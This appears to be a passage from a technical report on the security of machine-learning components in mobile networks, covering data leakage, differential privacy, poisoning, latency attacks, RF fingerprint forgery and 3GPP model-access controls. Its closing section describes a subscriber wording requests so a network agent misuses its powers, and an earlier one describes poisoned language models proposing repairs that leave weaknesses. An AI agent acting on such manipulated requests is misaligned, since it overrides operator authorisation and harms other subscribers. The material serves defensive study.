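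The evidence of copying is more direct. The team counted an output as extractable if it repeated at least ten consecutive tokens from the training data. A token is one byte for NetSSM, the generator that leaked the most, and one hexadecimal digit for TrafficLLM. On four of the five datasets, at least 40 percent of both generators' outputs met this test. Ten tokens is a short run, but the copying was concentrated in the parts of packets that carry device and network addresses. On most datasets, more than 80 percent of the distinct source IP addresses that NetSSM generated were real ones from its training data. In the worst case, it also reproduced the complete pattern of which devices communicated with each other among the 100 busiest connections.

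These leaks breach both confidentiality and privacy. A device address can expose a person, and a map of an organisation's busiest servers is a business secret that helps an intruder choose targets. Frequent addresses were the most likely to leak, so important servers are at particular risk. Two datasets still leaked in other ways even though the membership attack did poorly on them, so a good score on a membership test is not enough to clear a model for release.

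Replacing the addresses before training stopped the verbatim copying, but it also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that the team then trained on the synthetic traffic by 4 to 11 percentage points.

### What link encryption leaves open

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it does not protect against the recipient, who has to decrypt the message to use it. For example, a customer can copy a model through authorised queries even when the connection is encrypted.

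Radio also leaks information unrelated to the content of messages. To aim a beam at a receiver, a transmitter needs to know how the channel changes its signal, so the receiver measures the channel and sends back a report. Walls, furniture and bodies affect the channel, so the reports change when somebody moves. According to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), common versions of Wi-Fi send these reports unencrypted, and earlier experiments used them to identify users, recognise gestures and locate people. Simple countermeasures, such as reporting the channel more coarsely, have no formal privacy guarantee and often make the beam worse.

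Encrypting the reports would protect them from eavesdroppers, but the access point would still need to read them. An outsider can also measure reflections directly, without the reports. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, warn that unauthorised sensors can use a legitimate transmitter's signals to work out a target's location, size, shape and movement. Encrypting the signal's content does not prevent this, and end-to-end encryption cannot protect a target who is not part of the communication, such as a passer-by with no phone.

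### Why semantic communication is hard to encrypt

Some proposed systems make the message itself hard to encrypt. A conventional link compresses a picture into bits, encrypts them, and then adds redundancy so the receiver can correct errors. Semantic communication sends only the information the receiver needs for its task, such as the features that show whether a picture contains a pedestrian. Ordinary encryption still works if compression and transmission remain separate steps.

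Encryption is difficult to add to designs that merge source coding and channel coding. In DeepJSCC (deep joint source-channel coding), a neural network maps features of the source directly to the values that the transmitter sends. A little noise then causes a little distortion instead of a failed message, so the receiver can recover a rough picture even over a very poor channel. Digital encryption, however, works on exact bits. An engineer could convert the features to bits and encrypt those, but the receiver would then have to recover the bits correctly before decrypting them, which would remove much of the benefit of the merged design.

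Without encryption, the tolerance of noise that helps the intended receiver also helps an eavesdropper, who may get a rough picture even from a weak signal. Sending less data offers some protection, since a receiver can't leak data it never received. But the features needed for a task may themselves be sensitive.

One alternative is to rely on the channel for secrecy. Information theorists have shown that a sender can keep a message secret without a key if the intended receiver has a better channel than the eavesdropper. Later work relaxed this condition for channels that vary over time. However, an operator rarely knows where an eavesdropper is, so a security objective that depends on this method includes an assumption that is hard to check.

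### Shared updates in federated learning

In federated learning, each phone trains a shared model on its own data and sends an update to a central server, which combines the updates from many phones. An update is often a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The raw data never leaves the phone, but the gradient depends on it.

An attacker who holds a gradient can start with made-up data, calculate the gradient it would produce, and adjust the data until the two gradients match. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces how researchers extended this approach from single examples to large batches, text and repeated rounds of training.

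For radio maps, which show how signal strength varies from place to place, an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the data at all. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction*, studied a model that divides a city into cells and estimates the height of the obstacles in each. Measurements from a phone mostly affect the estimates for nearby cells, so the largest numbers in its update tend to cluster around the user. Their attacker simply averages the positions of the cells, giving more weight to those with larger numbers:

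estimated position = Σ |G_m| c_m / Σ |G_m|,

where c_m is the position of cell m and G_m is the corresponding number in the update. If three cells at 0, 50 and 100 metres along a street have values of 6, 3 and 1, the estimate is (0 + 150 + 100) / 10 = 25 metres. On synthetic city data, the typical error of attacks of this kind was 7 to 9 metres in the first round of training and about 30 metres by the 200th. Encrypting the upload would not have helped, because the server is the attacker.

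The severity of the risk depends on the system and the data. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that gradient attacks by malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems with suitable detection. Large batches make reconstruction harder because they average many examples together, and phones can check the server's model for signs of tampering before they train on it. Neither protects location data well. In *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that an attack on a batch of cellular measurements recovers the user's average location, and that a series of these averages reveals a rough trajectory. Their server only observes the updates, so there would be no tampering to detect. They propose changing what the server receives, for instance by choosing misleading batches or combining updates from users with different trajectories.

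### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one privacy unit, which is the person or record under protection. For a learned component, M is the training procedure and its result is the trained model. The most common method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can influence a training step and then adds random noise. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ allows for a small probability that the main guarantee fails.

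The guarantee translates directly into a limit on membership inference. *That which we call private* (2019) gives it as

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1 percent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7 percent of members. If ε is 5, the bound rises to 148 percent, so it does not limit the attacker at that false-positive rate.

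Researchers have also tightened the limit on advantage. Yeom and colleagues' original bound, e^ε − 1, comes to 1.72 when ε is 1, although advantage can never exceed 1. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) improved it to

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

which gives 0.46 when ε is 1 and 0.05 when ε is 0.1. The privacy row in the steering model's table allowed an attacker to be right 52 percent of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.04. If the attacker's question were whether a record was in the training data, guaranteeing that figure would take an ε of about 0.08.

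Few deployed systems come close to an ε small enough for a strong differential privacy guarantee. The 2020 US Census used an ε of 19.61, and e^19.61 is about 330 million. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that the label "differential privacy" can suggest a theoretical guarantee that no longer means much at such values. A large ε doesn't prove that the data leaks, since the formula describes the worst case. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (Mangala, Rangwala and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ε of 5 reduced the correlation between reconstructed and real medical data by 70 percent. But when ε is large, the evidence for protection comes from tested attacks rather than the mathematical guarantee. NIST recommends adding audits, for example by planting recognisable records in the training data and testing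 whether they can be detected in the model's output.

The choice of privacy unit matters as much as ε. A phone may contribute hundreds of measurement reports, and a guarantee for one report is much weaker for the whole phone. If δ is zero, an ε of 0.08 per report guarantees only an ε of 8 across 100 reports. The bounds on advantage above also assume that records are independent, but successive reports from one phone are not. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the limit on an attacker's advantage can become very large when records depend on each other. An operator should therefore normally make the subscriber the privacy unit.

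The main drawback of the noise is lower accuracy, though it may also conflict with robustness. Good design can reduce the loss of accuracy. Tian and colleagues shaped their noise to fit the layout of the radio map, which raised the attacker's location error from about 30 metres to more than 180. The map's error was only about 0.2 dB worse than with conventional uniform noise, but that comparison leaves out the accuracy lost by adding any noise at all.

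### What differential privacy does not protect

Differential privacy would help against the analyst at the start of this section only if the noise were added before the reports reached the operator. *Network-Aware Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that the traditional, central version assumes a trusted server, which collects the raw reports and adds noise to its answers. The operator still holds every report, so the analyst can draw the same inference as before. In the local version, each phone adds noise before it sends anything. This removes the need to trust the operator, but it takes much more noise in total and makes the results less useful. It is also a poor fit for reports that the network needs in order to serve a particular phone, since a handover decision, for example, depends on accurate measurements.

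NIST states that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it is designed to protect the training data. A customer can copy a differentially private forecasting model as easily as any other.

Differential privacy leaves many of the operator's secrets unprotected. It hides the effect of one subscriber while preserving patterns across many, and those patterns may be commercially sensitive. For example, a competitor might want to know what share of the training data came from a particular business district. Property inference attacks seek such overall properties, and NIST reports that differential privacy has failed to stop them in several studies. An operator that wants to keep these properties secret needs a separate confidentiality objective for them.

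Private training does not protect the data that a finished model receives. If the steering model receives today's measurements from a nearly empty cell, its forecast may reveal that someone is there, even if engineers trained it privately on last year's data.

A differential privacy guarantee covers only the data to which the noise is applied. Tran and colleagues added noise to selected packet fields before training, with ε set to 0.1 or 1. Those fields became harder to exploit, but the membership attack's true-positive rate changed by only −0.03 to +0.07. In 2025, NIST published guidelines for evaluating vendors' differential privacy claims. An operator buying a "differentially private" model should ask for the values of ε and δ, the privacy unit, the stage at which noise is added, and the data it covers.

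## Integrity and availability

An attacker can corrupt a network's data or stop its service without learning anything secret. ITU's *Security in Telecommunications and Information Technology* defines data integrity as the property that nobody has altered the data without authority. If data is corrupted anyway, the user should find out. Availability means that authorised users can reach equipment, stored data and services when they need them, and ITU counts disaster recovery as part of it.

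These definitions suit a file server, but a learned component can receive unaltered data, run on time and still give a wrong answer. Some newer definitions of integrity are broad enough to cover this. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) defines integrity as assurance that information and the methods for processing it are accurate and complete. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) defines it as a guarantee that data are complete, correct and free from tampering. "Unaltered" and "correct" are separate requirements, so a contract that requires only "integrity" lets the supplier choose whichever is easier to meet.

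### Four things that need integrity

In a learned component, "integrity" can refer to the stored data, the model file, the measured input or the output.

| What should be intact | Example of a failure | Would a signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | An intruder edits last month's load reports before training | Yes, if someone signed the reports before the edit |
| Model file | An intruder swaps the steering model on its way to a base station | Yes |
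| Measured input | A second transmitter adds a perturbation to a signal in the air | No |
| Output | The modulation classifier labels a QPSK signal as 16-QAM | No |

Checksums and signatures protect the stored data and the model file. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file so that almost any accidental change to the file changes the number. But an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the checksum as well. A digital signature is harder to forge because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one.

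ETSI's telecom report describes a procedure for sending models to phones in which the phone runs a security check on the model before using it. The signalling channel also protects against replay. Without that protection, an attacker could resend an old model that has a valid signature and a known weakness.

Checking a model when it is delivered does not detect later changes to it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an attack that flipped 31 bits in an object detector's parameters and made it up to about 20 times slower. An operator worried about such attacks would have to recheck the parameters while the model is running.

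### Valid signatures on misleading data

Signatures can't protect a measurement from a disturbance that comes before digitisation, because the disturbance is already in the received signal when a converter turns it into numbers that software can sign. A valid signature proves only that nobody has changed the numbers since they were signed.

According to ETSI's problem statement, an evasion attack need not compromise the integrity of the system, which "simply behaves as it should", but ETSI also lists evasion as a threat to integrity. These statements are compatible if the first refers to the integrity of the model file and the second to the integrity of the output.

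Authentic data can also be false. When a subscriber's phone sends the steering model a false measurement, the network can confirm only which phone sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in cooperative spectrum sensing, where several receivers report whether a channel is in use. A dishonest participant can falsify its reports to fool the classifier that relies on them.

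According to Berghoff and colleagues, cryptography can protect a training data set on its way from a trusted source, but nobody can be sure that the data were correct to begin with. Even without an attacker, as many as 30 percent of the labels may be wrong. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack on Polygraph, a tool that learned to recognise computer worms from their network traffic. The attackers mixed misleading traffic into the worm's own, and Polygraph learned patterns that had little to do with how the worm behaved. Signing the recorded traffic would not have prevented this, because the recording would have been an accurate copy of what the attackers sent.

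Operators can guard against false but authentic data by checking it against independent evidence. For example, an operator could compare a phone's report with the base station's own measurements of that phone, or with reports from other phones nearby. This makes deception harder but not impossible, since an attacker with 20 phones can send matching false reports from all of them.

### When wrong answers amount to no service

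A failure of integrity seems to become a failure of availability when enough outputs are wrong. Suppose an attack lowers a modulation classifier's accuracy to 9 percent, no better than random guessing. The classifier still answers every query within milliseconds, but a spectrum monitor that depends on it has in effect lost the service.

Papernot and colleagues consider integrity meaningful both for a model and for the system around it, but find availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". A trained classifier returns some class for any input, and only the surrounding system has users who need access and deadlines to meet. Papernot and colleagues also observe that attackers use similar methods to attack both integrity and availability, such as poisoning the training data or lowering the model's confidence.

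Berghoff and colleagues go further in a footnote, describing the prevalent attacks on availability as the result of large-scale violations of the integrity of a system's outputs. They concede that this differs from the usual meaning of the terms, but say that the research field has widely adopted it. ETSI similarly argues in its problem statement that if adversarial inputs stop a model from meeting its specification, the required service is unavailable to the user.

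Conversely, a loss of availability at the input can cause a loss of integrity at the output. Models may perform badly when some of their inputs are missing, so an attacker who blocks the load reports from cell B could make the steering model's forecasts wrong.

One way to put both objectives on a single scale is to count useful answers:

share of useful answers = P(on time) × P(correct, given on time).

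A classifier that answers 99.9 percent of queries on time with 9 percent accuracy gives correct, timely answers to about 9 percent of queries, as does one that answers only 9.5 percent on time with 95 percent accuracy. The formula treats them as equally bad, but an operator would much rather have the slow one, because the operator can see which answers are missing and switch to another method. With the inaccurate classifier, 91 percent of the answers are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. This seems a good reason to keep integrity and availability separate even when the loss of service is equally large.

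Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, instead distinguish integrity and availability violations by the type of error made by a filter that blocks harmful input, such as a spam filter or an intrusion detector. Letting an attack through violates integrity, because the attacker can then reach the system's assets. Blocking legitimate input violates availability, because the filter itself denies the service. This distinction doesn't depend on the number of inputs affected, so an attack that gets one particular legitimate email blocked is an attack on availability.

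This scheme suits an anomaly detector that can cut off suspicious phones. It's less useful for the modulation classifier, since misclassifying QPSK as 16-QAM neither admits an intruder nor blocks anyone. Barreno and colleagues limit their analysis to classifiers with two classes.

### One wrong label or thousands

If an attacker makes a spectrum monitor mislabel one illegal transmitter, the integrity of the output has failed, but this hardly counts as a loss of availability because the monitor still works for everything else. However, a single error can deny service if equipment acts on it. For instance, a false radar report in the shared US band takes a channel away from a base station's users. The effect on availability therefore depends on how much service relies on the wrong outputs, and the number of wrong outputs is only a rough guide to it.

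Mass misclassification is the best case for merging the two objectives, but it requires a threshold. A monitor that compiles monthly statistics on how people use a band might cope with 70 percent accuracy. A base station that must make way for radar could not. Unless the operator states the lowest acceptable accuracy, "large-scale" has no definite meaning. (Whether correct outputs need an objective of their own is a question for the later discussion of robustness.)

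The merging argument fails for inputs that exhaust computing time, because every answer may be correct and still arrive too late to use.

### Exhausting computing time

An ordinary denial-of-service attack usually floods a system with requests, and operators respond by limiting how many each sender can make. Gu and colleagues explain that in a latency attack, a single input of normal size makes the model perform far more computation than usual, so limits on the number and size of requests may not stop it. Because the prediction may stay the same, a monitor that tracks only accuracy can miss the attack.

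The attack works only on models whose workload depends on the input. Some networks have early exits and stop calculating once their confidence score is high enough. An attacker can design an input that keeps the score low, so that the network runs through all its layers. Object detectors are vulnerable because they generate many candidate boxes around possible objects and then remove the overlapping ones, which takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of boxes.

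In digital tests, an attack called Groundswell increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the total processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, exceeding the researchers' 30-millisecond limit. The detector also found only 18 percent of the objects it had found before. A gentler version of the attack preserved 64 percent of them but took 24.0 milliseconds, which was within the limit.

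Whether a slowdown matters depends on the slack, the time between finishing a job and its deadline. Suppose a classifier receives a block of samples every 10 milliseconds, processes one block at a time, and must finish each within 10 milliseconds of its arrival. If a block normally takes 6 milliseconds, a slowdown of 50 percent is harmless. If the time doubles to 12 milliseconds, the first block is 2 milliseconds late, the second has to wait for the first and is 4 milliseconds late, and the hundredth is 200 milliseconds late. A modest slowdown can become a serious loss of service if it continues. For a battery-powered sensor, the extra energy use may matter more than the delay.

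These attacks may not be practical. Gu and colleagues report an independent evaluation in which none of four attacks on object detectors transferred between versions or sizes of the detector. Each of three defences also removed all four attacks' effect on the number of detected objects. A simple modulation classifier that performs the same calculations on every input is even less exposed to such attacks, at least on ordinary graphics processors, which generally do not skip multiplications by zero. The risk would grow if engineers added early exits to save power.

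Gu and colleagues' main proposed defence is to limit the work entering a computationally intensive stage. Limiting only the results that leave it is too late, because the model has already done the computation. An operator would still have to set the limit carefully, since a low one could discard legitimate input on a busy day.

### Poisoning a shared model

An attacker can also slow a model down by tampering with its training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few model updates can increase the finished model's energy use and delay on every input. The attack can almost completely cancel the benefit of hardware accelerators. The paper also found that repairing the model may be too expensive for most users.

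In federated learning, phones send model updates to a server, and an attacker can corrupt the model by sending false ones. Suppose 100 phones each send a number for one parameter and the server takes the average. If 99 phones send +1, an attacker who controls the other phone can turn the average into −1 by sending −199. The server can prevent this by rejecting any number outside the range −2 to 2. The attacker could then lower the average only to 0.97, and would need to control 34 of the 100 phones to make it negative. Signing each update would not help, because the attacker's phones are genuine participants.

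NIST and ETSI use the term "model poisoning" differently. NIST includes malicious updates under it. ETSI's problem statement calls these updates "algorithm poisoning" and uses "model poisoning" for replacing the deployed model with another one. A signature can stop the replacement but not the malicious updates, so a supplier could truthfully promise protection against "model poisoning" in ETSI's sense and still leave the shared model exposed.

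For poisoned training data, theory gives a limit on what any defence can promise. Papernot and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and others that a learning algorithm can achieve an error rate of ε only if the share of training data under the attacker's control, β, satisfies

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε).

An operator that wants 95 percent accuracy (ε = 0.05) must therefore keep the attacker's share below about 4.8 percent. This limit is for the worst case, and real attacks can require a much larger share. In one experiment on an older type of classifier, attackers had to change about 40 percent of the labels to degrade its performance if they picked labels at random, or about 30 percent if they chose which ones to change. The formula is still useful for setting an attack budget. For example, if outsiders supply a fifth of the training data and the operator can't check any of it, no algorithm can guarantee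 95 percent accuracy against all of them working together.

### Anomaly detection and self-healing

Poisoning is a particular problem for functions that monitor the rest of the network. The core network's analytics function can flag phones that seem hijacked, that keep switching between neighbouring cells, or that may be taking part in a flooding attack. ETSI's telecom report cites an experiment in which researchers added certain malicious patterns to the training data as examples of benign activity. The resulting detectors worked well in general but consistently missed those patterns. An evasion attack can have a similar effect without changing the training data, since small, smooth changes to a series of measurements can make a detector classify an anomaly as normal with high confidence.

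Detectors that keep learning are easier to poison. Papernot and colleagues describe a simple one that raises an alarm when a reading is too far from the average of recent readings. Suppose the average covers 100 readings and the limit is 10 units. An attacker who replaces a typical reading with one just inside the limit moves the average by about 0.1 units, so the next false reading can be slightly further out. By repeating this many times, the attacker can move the average until the real attack looks normal, without any of the false readings triggering an alarm.

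A self-healing network detects a fault, identifies its cause and chooses how to repair it. The repair may include manual steps, configuration changes and software patches. According to ETSI, a language model could generate all of these, and the network could apply them automatically when no manual step is needed.

ETSI describes ways to attack each stage. A poisoned diagnostic model could identify the wrong component as faulty, which might trigger a harmful repair or distract engineers from a second attack. A poisoned repair model could propose a fix that appears to work but leaves a weakness for the attacker to exploit. Language models sometimes write vulnerable code even without poisoning, so ETSI suggests running their output in an isolated environment to limit the damage. These accounts are mostly hypothetical, and ETSI does not cite incidents from operating networks.

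In such a system, an integrity failure can stay hidden for months before it affects availability. The repair seems to work, the service continues, and customers notice nothing until someone exploits the weakness. A test of current service would miss the problem. Recovery is also harder than restoring a damaged file, because the latest backup may contain the same poisoned model. The operator needs a version from before the poisoning and a record of which data trained each version. Berghoff and colleagues consider documentation of how the data were collected mandatory for tracing such problems. Signatures are useful here after all, since they let the operator confirm that the restored model is the older version.

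### Jamming and designed perturbations

Long before receivers contained learned components, attackers could deny service by jamming, which means transmitting interference strong enough that the receiver can no longer make out the signal. A designed perturbation can also deny service by making the receiver's model fail. Sagduyu and colleagues state that attacks on wireless learning systems are stealthier and more energy-efficient than conventional jamming. They give no measurements for this comparison, though Sadeghi and Larsson's simulations with random noise are consistent with the claim.

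Power also affects how easily an operator can notice the attack. Suppose a jammer has to match the power of the legitimate signal at the receiver, while a perturbation does the same damage with a tenth of that power (−10 dB). Ignoring receiver noise, the jammer roughly doubles the total received power, an increase of 3 dB. The perturbation raises it by about 10 percent, or 0.4 dB, which could easily pass for ordinary variation in the channel.

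The symptoms of an attack depend on what the model does. If the target is a learned receiver that decodes data, the usual error checks will reveal that blocks are missing, although engineers may blame a poor connection. A modulation classifier may have no error check, so the operator gets a wrong label without warning. In a system that monitors for unusual transmissions, a wrong label could be worse than an obvious outage.

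Jamming requires little knowledge beyond the frequency and can disrupt every receiver in range. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, usually has to be designed for the path to a particular antenna, and it harms only services that depend on the model. A conventional receiver may therefore still decode a signal that the classifier can no longer identify.

Jammers can also save energy by choosing when to transmit. Sagduyu and colleagues describe attackers who train their own model to predict when a victim will transmit, and jam only at those times. If the victim transmits a tenth of the time, a jammer with perfect predictions needs a tenth of the energy of one that jams continuously, the same saving as in the −10 dB example. To find out how much extra risk its learned components create, an operator should therefore compare designed perturbations with the most efficient jammer an attacker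 could build.

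## Authentication, authorisation and non-repudiation

Authentication establishes who someone is, authorisation determines what they may do, and non-repudiation stops them from later denying that they did it. Suppose a contractor logs in to a management system under her own name and replaces the steering model in a city where she has no work. Authentication succeeded, because the system identified her correctly, but authorisation failed. If the only record is a log that every administrator can edit, non-repudiation fails as well, since she can say that a colleague added her name.

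For a learned component, these questions arise for at least four kinds of party.

| Party | Who is it? | What may it do? | What must it be unable to deny? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Which base station sent this load report? | Report on its own cells | Sending the report |
| Model supplier | Which firm built this file? | Deliver models for one task | Releasing version 7 |
| Model user | Which customer sent this query? | Get forecasts for certain cells, up to a daily limit | Requesting the forecast |
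| Software agent | Which agent is this, and who is it acting for? | Change certain settings until a set time | Ordering the change |

Mobile networks have long had answers for base stations and customers. The last row is the least settled.

### Keys and fingerprints

A SIM card and its home network share a secret key. To authenticate the phone, the network sends a fresh random number, and the card uses the key to compute a response. An attacker without the key who guesses a 64-bit response has about one chance in 18 quintillion of being right, while a genuine card almost always passes. The check proves only that the key is present, so anyone who copies the key can pass from any device.

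A learned model can recognise a device by its radio signal. *A Survey of Machine Learning-based Physical-Layer Authentication in Wireless Communications* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hardware fingerprints from channel fingerprints. A hardware fingerprint comes from small manufacturing flaws, such as an oscillator that runs slightly off its intended frequency, and differs even between devices from the same batch. A channel fingerprint describes the path between transmitter and receiver, so it can characterise a device's position as well as its identity (Hoang, Vahid and colleagues, 2023, *Physical Layer Authentication and Security Design in the Machine Learning Era*). Channel fingerprints work better for a fixed sensor than for a phone in a moving car.

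Learned checks appeal to designers of cheap sensors because they need few extra messages and little computing power on the device. Meng and colleagues also argue that most cryptographic methods are vulnerable to replay, but this seems overstated for a check like the SIM card's. That check uses a new random number each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded response, although they could still relay a live exchange. An operator can replace a stolen key, but can't change a radio's fingerprint without replacing the hardware, because the fingerprint comes from flaws in the radio itself.

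### False acceptance and false rejection

A learned authentication check typically produces a score and compares it with a threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine devices it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

Suppose a network receives a million connection attempts a day and one in 10,000 comes from an impostor. That makes 100 attempts by impostors and 999,900 by genuine devices. If the authentication check wrongly accepts 1 percent of impostors and wrongly refuses 1 percent of genuine devices, it lets in one impostor and refuses 9,999 genuine attempts. Only 99 of the 10,098 refusals, about 1 percent, involve impostors, so an engineer who investigated every refusal would spend nearly all of that time on genuine devices.

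A looser threshold might cut false rejections to 0.1 percent and raise false acceptances to 10 percent. The check would then reject about 1,000 genuine devices and accept 10 impostors. Retries increase an impostor's chance of getting in. At a false acceptance rate of 1 percent, an impostor who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

These rates are assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever attacks are rare. It suggests using a learned check to decide when to require stronger proof, rather than relying on it alone. An additional key check for 10,098 devices a day is a small burden, but disconnecting them would be a serious loss of service.

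### Copying a radio's fingerprint

The 1 percent false acceptance rate applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) tests an attacker who imitates a target device. The attacker records a Bluetooth transmission from the device and uses a neural network to estimate eight of the device's hardware flaws. Software then generates a new message with the same flaws and whatever content the attacker wants. The attacker has no access to the victim's receiver or classifier.

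With 12 enrolled devices, the victim's classifier attributed more than 97 percent of the forged signals to the intended target, against about 8 percent by chance. With 31 devices, the success rate fell to between 39.6 and 50.3 percent, against about 3 percent by chance. Larger groups contain more devices with similar flaws, so the classifier more often confuses one with another. An attacker who only wants access may not care which enrolled device the classifier picks, so the lower success rate offers the operator little reassurance.

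These figures are for signals fed directly into the classifier. The researchers also transmitted forgeries over the air from 1.5 to 7 metres away. The attacker's transmitter adds flaws, but once the attacker measured and corrected for them, the results came close to those for direct input. The forgeries still succeeded less often as the received signal weakened.

This result is important because the attacker needs to know so little. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) had already reported success rates above 95 percent in simulation, but when Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested that attack, it worked well only with full access to the victim's classifier. They also found a partial defence. Classifiers that used the rate of change of the signal's phase, instead of the raw samples, were the hardest to fool and the most accurate when the location or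 channel changed.

An attacker may be able to impersonate a transmitter without modelling its hardware flaws. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tested a classifier that reached 99.95 percent accuracy in training on four legitimate transmitters. An attacker recorded the transmitters' signals during enrolment and replayed them later, and 95.96 percent of the replays passed as a legitimate device. The classifier had learned features of the surroundings and the signal pattern along with the hardware flaws. At a new time and place, it also mistook one genuine device for another in 98.71 percent of cases. Rejecting low-confidence answers did not provide enough protection, because the classifier could be confident in wrong answers.

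If the 100 impostors in the example could all imitate devices with 97 percent success, 97 of them would get in and the other three would be hidden among 10,002 refusals. An operator should therefore measure false acceptance with impostors who imitate devices, because a rate measured with random strangers is almost useless for predicting how often imitators get in.

### Real identities and false data

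Authentication limits how many sources one attacker can pretend to be, although an authenticated sensor can still send false data, as the phones that mislead the steering model do. Meng and colleagues describe the Sybil attack, in which an attacker creates many false identities to influence a network's decisions. If the steering model accepted reports from unauthenticated phones, an attacker could imitate a thousand of them with one laptop. With authentication, an attacker who wants to send reports as 20 phones needs 20 subscriptions or has to hijack 20 phones.

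Authentication therefore partly determines the attack budget. It also lets the operator exclude a source found to have sent false data, provided the attacker can't easily obtain another identity.

### Who may fetch or train a model

In the 5G core, a repository function keeps a register of the other network functions and issues access tokens, which are short-lived proofs of permission. 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), the 5G security standard, uses these tokens to control the sharing of models. Fetching a model from the analytics function that trained it works roughly as follows:

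1. The training function registers a list of vendors whose products may fetch its models, with a separate list for each type of analytics.
2. A function that wants a model asks for a token, giving its own vendor and the type of analytics.
3. The repository function checks the vendor against the list and issues the token.
4. The training function verifies the token and adds the requester to the permitted recipients of that model.
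5. If the model is in a separate store, the requester needs a second token, and the store also checks the list of permitted recipients.

A recipient that trains models may also pass them on, so the repository function checks that the recipient's vendor list is a subset of the original vendor's. If vendor A shares with B and C, while B shares with C and D, the repository function refuses B's request for A's model, because D could otherwise obtain it through B. The function that locates phones must follow the same procedure to fetch a positioning model.

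In federated learning between analytics functions, the server needs a token, and its vendor must be on each client's list of allowed vendors. Clients need no separate authorisation to receive the shared model, since they can join only if the server selects them. These rules control who takes part in training, but they do not stop a selected client from sending a poisoned update.

Queries also require access tokens. When an analytics function in another operator's network requests a forecast, the home operator checks which types of analytics that network may receive, and can anonymise or restrict the response.

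The scheme depends heavily on the repository function, because a training function cannot verify a requester's vendor for itself. A false entry in the register could therefore defeat the later checks. 3GPP also requires encrypted storage unless the training function and the store belong to the same system, vendor and operator security domain. It leaves the encryption method to vendors and does not specify how to distribute the keys, so two vendors could both comply and still be unable to read each other's models.

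Permission to fetch a steering model should not include permission to put a new version into service, because doing so affects every phone in the area. Under the sharing procedure, only the function that stored a model can change its list of recipients, but the operator also has to decide who may activate a version. The operator could require two people to approve each activation, except when returning to the previous version in an emergency.

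Some of this work is unfinished. A February draft of 3GPP's *TR 33.786* (2026) still lists authorisation and secure model access as key issues for AI services at the application layer.

### Applications in open radio access networks

An open radio access network divides the base station into components that different vendors can supply. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) describes the intelligent controller that manages these components and can run applications from outside suppliers. Applications that act within about a second are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps. An xApp subscribes to reports from the base station and sends it control commands or policies. An rApp works with longer-term data and can send policies that guide the faster controller that runs xApps.

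An application with access to these interfaces should not have access to everything on them. A steering xApp needs to read cell loads and signal measurements, and to write handover settings for its own cells. It probably doesn't need subscribers' permanent identities, and it doesn't need to change transmit power. The operator can also limit the values an application may write, for example by rejecting any change of more than 3 dB to a handover threshold. This limit would still apply if an attacker fooled the model.

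Write access to shared data can give an application more power than it appears to. Suppose one application stores load measurements in a database and the steering application reads them. A third application that can edit the database controls the steering model's input, even if it has no permission to move phones. It could carry out an evasion attack without a radio. Reviewers should therefore trace where the data goes and treat permission to change a model's input as partial permission to make its decisions.

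### Agents and delegated permission

*Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (Gaba, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that is based on a language model, pursues goals, keeps a lasting memory and has authority to use outside tools. In a 6G network, a subscriber's agent might ask for an hour of smooth video, and a network agent would translate the request into changes to the network's settings.

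The network agent needs powers that the subscriber lacks. If it uses those powers for every request, a subscriber who words a request cleverly might get it to keep cell B empty for private use. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Authenticating the agent does not solve it, because the command does come from the agent.

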